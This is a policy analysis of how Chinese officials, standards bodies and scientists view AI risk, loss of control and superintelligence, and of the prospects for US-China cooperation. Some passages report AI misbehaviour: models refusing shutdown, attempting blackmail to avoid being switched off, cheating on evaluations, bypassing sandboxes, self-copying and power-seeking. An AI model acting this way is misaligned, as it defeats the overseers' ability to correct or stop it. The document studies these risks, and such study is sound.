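# Chinese views of AI risk, and the effect of closed AI research on international cooperation

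## What does "AI safety" mean in China, and whose views matter?

Chinese views of AI risk are the beliefs that officials, researchers, companies and ordinary people in China hold about the harm artificial intelligence could do. Foreign governments care about these views because China and the United States are the two main builders of advanced AI, and a limit on the most dangerous systems would achieve little if only one of them kept it. A government deciding whether to seek an agreement with China on superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, has to guess whether decision-makers in Beijing expect such a system, whether they fear it, and what they would give up to prevent it. It has little evidence beyond official speeches, technical standards, some polls, and the impressions that foreign experts bring home from meetings, and much of this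 reaches the government in translation.

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so talks about it start from frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. What counts as frontier changes every few months, and officials have begun to define it with numerical thresholds. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes export controls that two Chinese ministries proposed in October 2026. Under the draft, which is not in force, a model would count as frontier if it had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard.

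Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Two people who both say they fear loss of control may therefore have very different events in mind.

### One word for safety and security

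The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". Engineers who write in English use "safety" for preventing accidents in which a system harms the people and things around it, and "security" for protecting the system from attackers. Zhao (2026) gives the example of a renamed British institute in *此安全非彼安全* (English title: "Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), an appeal to Chinese engineers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and crime. English readers could see from the new name that the institute's job had shifted, but in Chinese the noun stays the same.

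Zhao thinks Chinese researchers see the difference between safety and security but have to infer it from context each time, and sometimes the context isn't enough. For example, suppose a self-driving car's maker claims to have addressed every hazard it has identified. An attacker who gets a false software update past the car's signature check defeats that claim. But reviewers who find only "an *anquan* problem" in the file may recheck the hazard analysis and never ask how the maker keeps attackers out.

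Officials extend *anquan* further, to the safety of the political order. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, oversaw a standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). An appendix lists 31 *anquan* risks in a model's training data and output. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power. The other groups are discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of personal rights and unreliable answers. None of the 31 is the risk that an AI system might act beyond human control. To test a model, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political risk, and at least 90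 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Other clauses deal with hackers and hidden backdoors.

In May 2026 the same committee issued guidelines on the "ethics-safety" of AI applications. The first minimum requirement is to maintain human control, according to *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) by SESEC, a European standards project in China. An earlier text by a state expert committee, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), said that people must have the right to terminate an AI system's operation at any time, but it named no penalty for ignoring this. So a company that reports good results on *anquan* may mean that its chatbot refuses to discuss the overthrow of the state, or that an operator can switch the system off.

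English versions of Chinese policy documents can differ on whether to use "safety" or "security". The content standard's official English title uses "security", but CSET's translators chose "safety" for most of the text because they judged that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with sabotage. A count of "AI safety" mentions in Chinese policy would therefore depend on which version was used.

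Foreign readers have already disagreed over such a case. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, took it as evidence that Chinese and Western developers agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and censorship, objected that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the content standard, and concluded that the signatories probably understood the word in its political sense. That conclusion may go too far. Helping to draft a rule on political content reflects what a company must do to sell its product in China, and the same company can also worry about catastrophe. But the objection does show that the word "safety" in the pledge is not enough to establish a shared fear of runaway AI.

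Context sometimes helps show what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, in a major policy decision known as the Third Plenum text. The clause came in a passage on public emergencies, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while online content had its own section. From this placement, Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, inferred that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It remained unclear which threats they meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, and an article in the *People's Daily* pointed to the risks of large models.

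Poll results come with no such context. If an interviewer asks in Chinese whether people worry about AI *anquan*, one respondent may say yes because of a leaked phone number, another because of fraud with faked voices, and a third because of machines that nobody can stop. An English headline saying that most Chinese people worry about "AI safety" would make it seem that all three fear unstoppable machines. Pollsters can avoid this by describing the event in the question instead of using the word *anquan*.

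The breadth of *anquan* also affects what China might raise in a negotiation. In September 2026 TC260 published the third version of its general guide to AI risks, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, the guide covers the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss, and adds threats to official ideology, "cognitive warfare" and supply losses caused by other countries' export controls. A Chinese delegation could therefore raise American limits on chip sales as a matter of AI *anquan*, which would be a normal use of the word.

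### Four beliefs that people run together

A person can believe that AI is useful and needs regulation without believing that it could escape human control or end humanity. Evidence for one of these four claims is often passed off as evidence for the next.

Chinese policy readily combines promoting AI with regulating it. People's Daily's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued guidelines in May 2026 on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The guidelines called for "safety and controllability" and also named 19 kinds of use to promote. Strict regulation also doesn't imply a fear that AI will escape human control. The content standard is strict, but someone who thought of AI only as a publishing tool could have written its entire list of risks.

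Chinese officials write about loss of control. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as showing signs of improving itself, and calls for vigilance over whether its development will outrun human foresight and control. But the term also covers smaller events, which could include an agent deleting the wrong files. Chinese guidelines on agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, list "operational loss of control" among the risks, and developers are to guard against it much as they guard against corrupted data and software flaws.

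Warning that AI could cause human extinction goes further than warning that it could get out of control. On 15 September 2026, reporters asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, about warnings from American researchers, one of whom had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. In the remarks quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), Guo spoke of safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" but did not mention extinction. This is weak evidence either way, since spokesmen choose their words for many reasons. Some Chinese experts do go further. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes Hong Yanqing, a professor in Beijing, who wrote that the second version of TC260's guide had brought "existential risks" into policy. His examples were uncontrollable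 AI and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. A person with bad intentions could use a helpful AI to develop such weapons even if the AI never escaped human control.

These differences affect what kind of agreement each side might want. An official who expects some systems to escape their controls, but trusts engineers to contain them, has reason to fund testing and emergency switches and perhaps to compare methods with other countries, but no obvious reason to stop building. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever builds it, has reason to want limits on both sides. Outlook India describes Chinese policymakers as generally treating AI as powerful but governable, which is closer to the first attitude. The same article quotes Brian Tse, head of the AI safety group Concordia AI, as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks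 but frame and rank them differently. Tse was describing experts, however, who would not be the ones signing a treaty.

### Who decides, and who only advises

Real power over AI policy lies with Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's Politburo and its Standing Committee, and the Party commissions through which they direct the ministries. The most useful guide to this structure is Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to begin a government dialogue on AI. Top leaders set the direction and give approval but seldom deal with regulatory detail. Almost all of China's AI regulations come from the bodies one level down.

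| Body | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; directs TC260 |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the plan to spread AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises the leadership on where the science is going; funds large projects |
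| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Sets industry standards; oversees CAICT, a think tank that tests AI systems |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts AI diplomacy, through its arms control department |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Runs export controls on technology |

This division of labour is recent. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of the period (2025), MOST took the lead after China's national AI plan of 2017, and the CAC had only a marginal part. The NDRC received its coordinating task after the release of ChatGPT, but no official has announced it, and Sheehan cannot say how the coordination works or how well. He warns that parts of his map are informed speculation, because outsiders find it very hard to follow the contests between ministries and between individuals.

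Advisers rank below the ministries. Sheehan finds that senior academics have more say in policy in China than in the United States, and company executives have less. Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory, has lectured the Politburo on AI. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, has publicly warned of extreme risks. Some advisers and institutions also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found little public reporting on it, and Sheehan doubts that it has any power beyond that of its members.

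Regulators oversee companies but also get help from them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei all helped draft the content standard. Companies have their own aims, as do researchers outside the advisory committees. The public is the largest group and the least involved in the decision. Chinese citizens do not choose the Politburo in competitive elections, so even a perfect poll of them would be poor evidence of what Politburo members think.

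The people in China best placed to talk to Americans often have little power in the system, as Sheehan points out, and those who have power often have little experience of such talks or little wish for them. This is awkward for foreign governments, and it means that foreigners who learn about "Chinese views" at conferences are hearing from an unusual sample.

### Two meanings of "closed-door"

Complaints about secrecy in Chinese AI often use the phrase "closed-door", which has two senses. Closed-door research is work whose methods, capabilities, safety tests or incidents outsiders cannot inspect. A closed-door meeting is a confidential conversation. Senior Chinese figures discussed AI safety in such meetings at a Shanghai conference in 2024. When research is secret, other countries have to guess what a laboratory has built, and a confidential meeting may be the only place where a scientist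 can tell foreign colleagues about it.

Closed-door research also happens outside China. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the parameters of their leading models, while several Chinese companies make theirs available for download. But a company that publishes a model's parameters can still hide how it trained the model and what went wrong in testing.

Two claims bear on whether a government should seek an agreement. The first is that outsiders know little about what people in China believe about advanced AI. This may be true of the Politburo but not of computer scientists, or of beliefs about extinction but not about regulation. The second is that limited transparency in Chinese AI research makes international cooperation on safety harder. For that to be right, Chinese research has to be closed in ways that matter for safety, cooperation has to depend on the missing information, and the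 secrecy has to make cooperation harder than rivalry and distrust between the two governments already do.

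## What do China's leaders and ministries say about losing control of AI?

Chinese officials at nearly every level have now said that people must keep control of AI. The highest-ranking statement is Xi Jinping's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Several China specialists commented on it in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project. One of them, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany, knows of no earlier time when Xi spoke of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it at a Politburo study session in January, but as part of a discussion of future technologies in general, and outsiders see only summaries of those sessions. The full text of the Shanghai speech is public in Chinese and English, and it does not mention superintelligence or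 human extinction.

### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi spoke about control twice. In the second of his four points, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). Near the end, he said the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控) must improve.

The phrase 防范失控 leaves unclear who might lose control, or of what. Since Xi had already spoken of human control over AI, runaway AI is the natural reading, but he didn't say how bad an event he had in mind. Arcesati adds that "controllability" (可控) in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to her to broaden human control to include preserving human judgment and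 power. On that view, a society that let algorithms make all its decisions would have lost control even if the algorithms worked as instructed.

The English version changes the emphasis in one place. Xi said in Chinese that China has always given development and *anquan* equal weight (始终坚持发展和安全并重), but in the English version China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Foreign readers therefore see Xi stressing safety, without the older and more familiar position of balancing it against growth.

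Arcesati found one possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the models themselves. Xi distinguished "inherent" risks (内生) from "secondary" ones (衍生), and an inherent risk could be a model that behaves unpredictably. But the term was already in official use. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says that TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, focused on inherent risks and risks in application. OhmyNews points out that the third version classes supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent risk. Xi's use of the term could therefore reflect concern about either unpredictable models or access to chips.

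Other officials have since repeated wording from the speech. In his September remarks on keeping AI under control, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry also mentioned the faster pace of AI, inherent and secondary risks, and AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, according to ETV Bharat. These phrases all closely match Xi's Chinese text. Guo's remarks are good evidence of the official line, but they shouldn't count as a second, independent warning.

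### Earlier warnings to foreign audiences

Chinese diplomats talked about control of AI well before Xi did. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of their statements. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that risks beyond human control must not occur, and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He feared that AI would become a "runaway wild horse". In 2026 Xi compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop both fast and steadily.

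At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious threat that people ignore. In the passage MIRI quotes, he said the threat would follow from reckless competition among countries, and he didn't describe an AI system escaping its operators. He offered to help write robust rules under the United Nations. The Foreign Ministry had proposed in October 2023 to discuss an international AI institution under the UN, and Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework in July 2025.

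Xi added little to what Zhang had told the Security Council three years earlier, but it was new for China's top leader to say it. In November 2025, eight months before Xi's speech, an expert committee at the World Internet Conference, which is organised by the CAC, the cyberspace regulator, published a report on AI risks to "even human survival". The report, written partly by foreigners, proposed emergency protocols under which countries could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the deployment of a model. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the group Concordia AI, noted that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions did not address AI safety, and concluded that experts rather than the top leadership were driving the discussion.

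### What the technical documents require

Xi's speeches set priorities for ministries, but the details of what companies should build are in mostly non-binding documents from expert committees and regulators. Wen told CCTV News that the third version of TC260's framework is guidance, not mandatory law, though regulators can measure companies against it. He thought companies might also follow it to win customers' trust.

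| Document | Provision on human control | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms of a state expert committee (2021) | People may end an AI system's operation at any time | No penalty named |
| TC260 Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Humans keep the final decision; circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer) | No |
| Guidelines on AI agents from three government bodies (May 2026) | Developers get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour; users keep the final decision (Outlook India) | Unclear: the title is "guidelines", but press reports speak of requirements |
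| TC260 Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Agents get an identity and minimal permissions; a person approves high-risk operations (OhmyNews) | No, but regulators can measure companies by it |
| National standard on agent safety | Drafting has begun (Outlook India) | It would be mandatory |

The provisions have become more specific. In 2021 the committee stated a right to switch AI off but didn't say how anyone would exercise it. Framework 2.0 puts human control first in an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, and it names mechanisms such as a circuit breaker, which halts a system automatically when something goes wrong, and one-click control, which leaves the decision to a person. In Framework 3.0 TC260 turned to agents, with rules that OhmyNews compares to a personnel department's. Each agent receives an identity, limited authority and a supervisor who approves dangerous steps. When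 a company retires an agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and ends any processes still running. These steps matter for loss of control because a program that is still running and has its passwords can keep acting after its owner believes it has stopped.

The framework's descriptions of risk have also become more specific. According to Outlook India, the framework includes the risk that advanced AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, which is close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control in the strict sense. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also covers actual cases of models that cheated on evaluations and refused commands to shut down.

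TC260 opens the preface to Framework 3.0 by repeating part of Xi's July speech word for word, then promises to look for answers to the four questions he put to his audience. The committee also added its own warning about AI improving itself (自我递归提升, "recursive self-improvement"), which Xi had not mentioned. That warning is better evidence of what the technical community thinks than anything copied from the speech. The drafters are also close to the regulator, since Xinhua lists a technical centre of the CAC among them. But the committee also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in its governance principles.

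Chinese guidance on AI can become binding rules. Within four months of the first framework's release in September 2024, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that some of these were in force by October 2025, and give the example of labelling AI-generated content, which serves the Party's long-standing interest in controlling information. Guidance on loss of control has not yet led to rules in this way. The mandatory standard on agents could be the first to do so, if its final text covers systems that resist their operators and not just systems that make careless errors.

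Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human existence. AI Safety in China reports that he considers the current rules fragmented and weakly implemented. It also reports that China's legislature does not treat a general AI law as urgent.

### Two officials, two lists of dangers

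Senior officials at different agencies describe the danger differently. Wang Lihong, of the CAC, said on 1 September 2026 that frontier models called for particular vigilance because they might bypass sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), get around safety limits and attack real systems outside. Outlook India reports this as a warning, so it created no new duty for companies. It is still the most concrete description of loss of control by a named Chinese regulator in this record, since Wang listed things a model might do, while Xi had named only the result.

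Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own list of six AI risks in the same month. According to HK01's summary, *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, the first risk is to political security, which hostile forces threaten with deepfakes and machine-written rumours. The others are automated cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies over technology, the failure of laws to keep up, and changes in warfare. All six dangers come from people using AI or from institutions that can't cope with it, and the list doesn't include AI escaping human control.

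Chen may not have listed loss of control separately because his ministry deals with spies and saboteurs, rather than because he dismisses the idea. But he wrote two months after Xi's speech, so it seems a senior official can still discuss the dangers of AI at length without treating loss of control as a danger of its own.

### How CAICT ranked loss of control

Speeches and frameworks list many risks but give little indication of which matter most. The think tank CAICT ranked the risks in a November 2025 report. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the ranking is based on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

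CAICT gave high priority to severe and likely risks that current systems already show. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries got medium priority, because they do relatively little harm but are likely and involve mature technology. AI becoming self-aware and loss of control connected with AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work) got medium-to-low priority. CAICT rated the harm as very high, the near-term likelihood as low and the technology as immature, but still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

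CAICT therefore ranks a leak of modest harm above a possible catastrophe. Likelihood and maturity together must outweigh severity in its scheme, but the summary gives no numerical weights that would explain why. Another common method, multiplying an event's probability by its cost, can easily give the opposite order. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leak is certain and costs a million yuan, while loss of control has a one in 10,000 chance of happening and would cost a trillion. The expected loss is one million yuan from the leak and 100 million from loss of control. Nobody has reliable figures, which may be why CAICT did not use this method.

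CAICT may also have counted one fact twice. Losing control of AGI is unlikely soon largely because AGI is immature, yet the risk is marked down on both criteria. On the other hand, the ranking was meant to guide governance, and a regulator can write and test a rule against data leaks today. It is much harder to say what a rule against runaway AGI should contain. CAICT could therefore give the risk a medium-to-low priority and still worry seriously about the long run, though the ranking suggests it saw no emergency in late 2025.

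CAICT's testing is in line with the ranking. Along with the report, it released security tests of 15 open-source coding models from Chinese companies, rating two as high risk and nine as medium. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. In April 2024, CAICT's general safety benchmark included questions on a model's appetite for power and hostility to humanity, but the update for early 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, describes this in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

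CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a separate report on safety governance from January 2026, cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to use blackmail to avoid being switched off up to 84 percent of the time. It lists "technical loss of control" (技术失控) among the systemic problems that older security methods cannot handle. If CAICT ranked the risk lower in November 2025 because of likelihood and maturity, these results are a reason to raise it, and CAICT may now rank it differently.

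### Do the official words show belief?

MIRI takes the record as a sign that China wants to coordinate on AI. Seven of the twelve entries in its memo are government statements or declarations that China signed. The other five concern scientists, scholars and CnAISDA, the network of safety institutions, and only these mention extinction or "existential" risk. Most of the official entries are calls for rules or cooperation, and just two, from Xi and Zhang, are about people losing control of AI in general. MIRI introduces Xi's speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. Xi called for measures to prevent that, which implies he thinks it possible but not that he thinks it likely.

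A sceptic can accept every quotation in the memo and still doubt that China would negotiate in good faith, because officials who repeatedly call for global governance get credit abroad and give up almost nothing. In the paragraph where Xi asked for human control, he also objected to countries that put their own security above that of others. Chen complains more openly about countries that restrict technology in the name of national security. Fear of AI may therefore be useful to China as an argument against export controls. China Media Project's objection to the companies' 2024 safety pledge also applies to officials, who may mean the safety of the regime when they say *anquan*.

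Both sides can also cite China's reaction to American calls for a slowdown. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies proposed slowing development. *China Daily* called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and Guo spoke of "fearmongering". A day later he made his remarks about preventing AI from getting out of control. Sceptics will say that Beijing rejected a slowdown as soon as someone offered one. But *China Daily* also complained that a global safety framework without China would not be global, and *Global Times* argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control. Those sound like the complaints of a government that wants to be included, or at least wants to be seen asking.

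The timing of Xi's speech is just as ambiguous. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged behind. Now that those models are near the frontier, according to Lu, the leaders face a bigger danger at home and have more to gain from looking responsible to foreign customers. Lu does not claim to know whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

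The domestic documents are harder to dismiss as diplomacy. TC260 released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China promoted a different initiative. Sheehan and Singer conclude from this, and from the framework's record of producing Chinese standards, that it is mainly meant for a domestic audience. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to tell its own engineers about circuit breakers. But the same documents are poor evidence that China wants to cooperate, because a country can fear runaway AI and decide to deal with it alone. Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 does not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. MIRI's case depends on China both believing in the risk and being willing to cooperate, and its best evidence of willingness comes from speeches to foreign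 audiences, where it is easiest to profess willingness without acting on it.

China's leaders could sincerely fear losing control of AI even if the sceptics are right that *anquan* means the safety of the regime. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A leadership preoccupied with its own power therefore has a selfish reason to fear such a system.

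Open-weight models are a harder test of how much Chinese officials fear losing control of AI, because a developer can't use a circuit breaker on copies that people have downloaded. Framework 2.0 acknowledges that criminals could retrain open models for harmful purposes, but the only countermeasure it offers is better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. In Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source in his first point and asked for human control in his second. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a strategic reason to encourage open source, since cheap open models make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If China now restricts access to its strongest models, that would be stronger evidence of fear than a speech, because China would be giving up some of that influence. But Arcesati warns that the motive might still be to stop know-how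 from leaking abroad.

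## What do Chinese AI researchers and companies think about superintelligence?

Several of China's most senior computer scientists have said publicly that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Leaders of state-backed laboratories discuss the same danger but want to keep building AI, and companies mostly treat safety as following government rules. The share of Chinese researchers who hold each view is unknown because the available surveys are not representative.

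### Scientists who warn of catastrophe

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. He said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", whether because of the machines' nature or because of malicious people. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote the speech in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a history of CnAISDA. Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have jointly warned of existential risks. In 2023 the scientists asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research spending to safety.

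Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said in 2023 that a future superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, and that if people are unkind to other forms of life, he sees no reason for it to be kind to humans (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). He concludes that the main obstacle to coexistence is humans, not AI. That follows only if a superintelligence takes its morals from human conduct, since a system with some unrelated goal could harm people however well they treated other forms of life. According to MIRI, Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

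Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, is closer to government than either of them. He advises the State Council and chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms on human control. He signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues, and with Yao he co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI. Zheng Nanning spoke to the Politburo at its study session on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned the Shanghai conference that self-improving AI could get out of control, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports.

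Some of these warnings are older than ChatGPT. Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend their own "right to survive" and harm people to do so.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a good reason to doubt that Chinese scientists say such things to impress foreigners, at least for the three men it covers (Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo). Most of their statements are in Chinese, and many come from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. The essay also allows for other motives, such as a wish to belong to a global class of visionaries. Scientists can speak most freely where the leadership has not yet settled on a view. So what they said about human control before Xi's speech of July 2026 is better evidence of private belief than what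 they say now, when they can simply repeat him, though talk of extinction still goes beyond anything he said.

### Laboratory heads who want to keep building

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory that was among the first in China to build large language models. In 2015 he wrote that there was no fundamental obstacle to a "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain. He argued that electronic parts can be faster than neurons, and that machines can work without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves. He hoped that such a mind would be less narrow than ours and that humanity could merge into it, though he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He has consistently forecast AGI for around 2045.

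Huang signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development. In a mid-2025 interview he gave no sign of having changed his mind about the pause, but he said the answer to risk was to speed up defences, which he compared to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear for being too sharp. Logogram points out that his own laboratory, BAAI, has produced little safety research. A 2021 paper on the risks of AGI, which he wrote with six colleagues, is also short on workable plans. They propose to instil human values through evolutionary algorithms, which breed better programs by trial and selection, but in the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and say that the only way is to copy a whole human brain in software.

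Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds frontier models and does much of China's best work on testing them for dangerous abilities. He complains that safety research lags behind capability research, and he proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which each gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety. On a graph of safety against capability, progress would then follow a 45-degree line. The law would be hard to enforce because neither quantity has an agreed unit, so a laboratory could make almost any steady progress fit the line by changing the scale of one axis.

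Zhou has backed his statements with more resources than Huang has. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, he presented a system for testing models and agents throughout their development, including their behavior when using tools. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the talk. Paul Triolo, who heard it, thought it showed how quickly Chinese testing was maturing. Zhou also wants developers to "make safe AI" from the start instead of making AI safe afterwards. The main paper behind this idea is SafeWork-R1, but Logogram finds its training methods hard to distinguish from those of other frontier models.

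### Doubters, and a philosophers' superintelligence

Zhang Bo, who helped to found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, worries more about present AI systems than distant scenarios. In 2022 he said researchers used to think they would lose control of robots only when the robots became as clever as people, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks fail in ways their makers can't explain or predict. At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons and worried more about deepfake fraud. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress present dangers.

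Even Zhang takes superintelligence seriously. He has said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them, and that AI with "subjective consciousness" could have catastrophic consequences. By "subjective consciousness" he probably means having long-term goals and an understanding of one's own situation. He sees a conflict between intelligence and control that better engineering might not remove, because a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent and complete control would remove it.

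None of the scientists quoted by Wasil and Durgin or by Logogram calls superintelligence impossible or confused. This is weak evidence that such an opinion is rare in China, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for people who acknowledged extreme risks, and Logogram chose three of the scientists most vocal about safety. Similarly, MIRI was collecting signs that China might cooperate, and Singer and colleagues were following the founders of a safety network. Researchers who think the subject is nonsense also have little reason to make speeches about it. The institution closest to this sceptical view is the think tank CAICT, which in 2025 accepted the danger from AGI but rated it unlikely in the near term.

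Ethicists at Fudan University in Shanghai take nearly the opposite view. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen et al., June 2026) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that significantly surpasses humans in key abilities to think and act, and says it is changing from an imagined problem into a real one. The ethicists reject the common picture of gradual progress from narrow tools through AGI to superintelligence, because they expect a break at the last step. They also reject the idea that AI is only an instrument, and the practice of sorting systems into levels.

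The Fudan report calls the danger a "spherical risk of an existential nature". The idea of the sphere comes from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. Roughly, the phrase means that superintelligence would change the whole setting in which people live, whereas an ordinary hazard does damage within that setting. "Existential" here refers mainly to changes in how humans exist, including new forms of life and new ways of living with machines. English readers who know the word from debates about extinction could easily misread the report as predicting that everyone will die.

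Yang and colleagues want to govern relations between people and machines by contract. Software would monitor for ethical conflicts, suspend those it could not resolve, and pass them to humans for a final decision. An "Ethicist AI" would put the contracts into practice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a state can walk away from an ordinary treaty once it grows strong enough. A superintelligence would by definition be stronger than its human partners. They reply that their contract is "positive", meaning that the parties don't enter it out of mere necessity. But this assumes a machine that wants to keep its word, and the original problem is whether anyone can build one.

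Still, the report shows that superintelligence is a respectable subject at a leading Chinese university. The report's advisers include a specialist from a national standards institute and Zhang Ping of Peking University, who thinks the law must soon specify who is liable when several AI agents cause harm together.

### Comparing statements in China and the United States

Wasil and Durgin compared what leading figures in China and the United States say about extreme risks from AI. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能), then used the results to find further search terms, such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐), the work of making an AI's goals match human intentions. They prioritized statements by officials and by senior academics who advise them. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. They followed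 a similar procedure for the United States, focusing on policymakers and testimony to bodies such as Congress.

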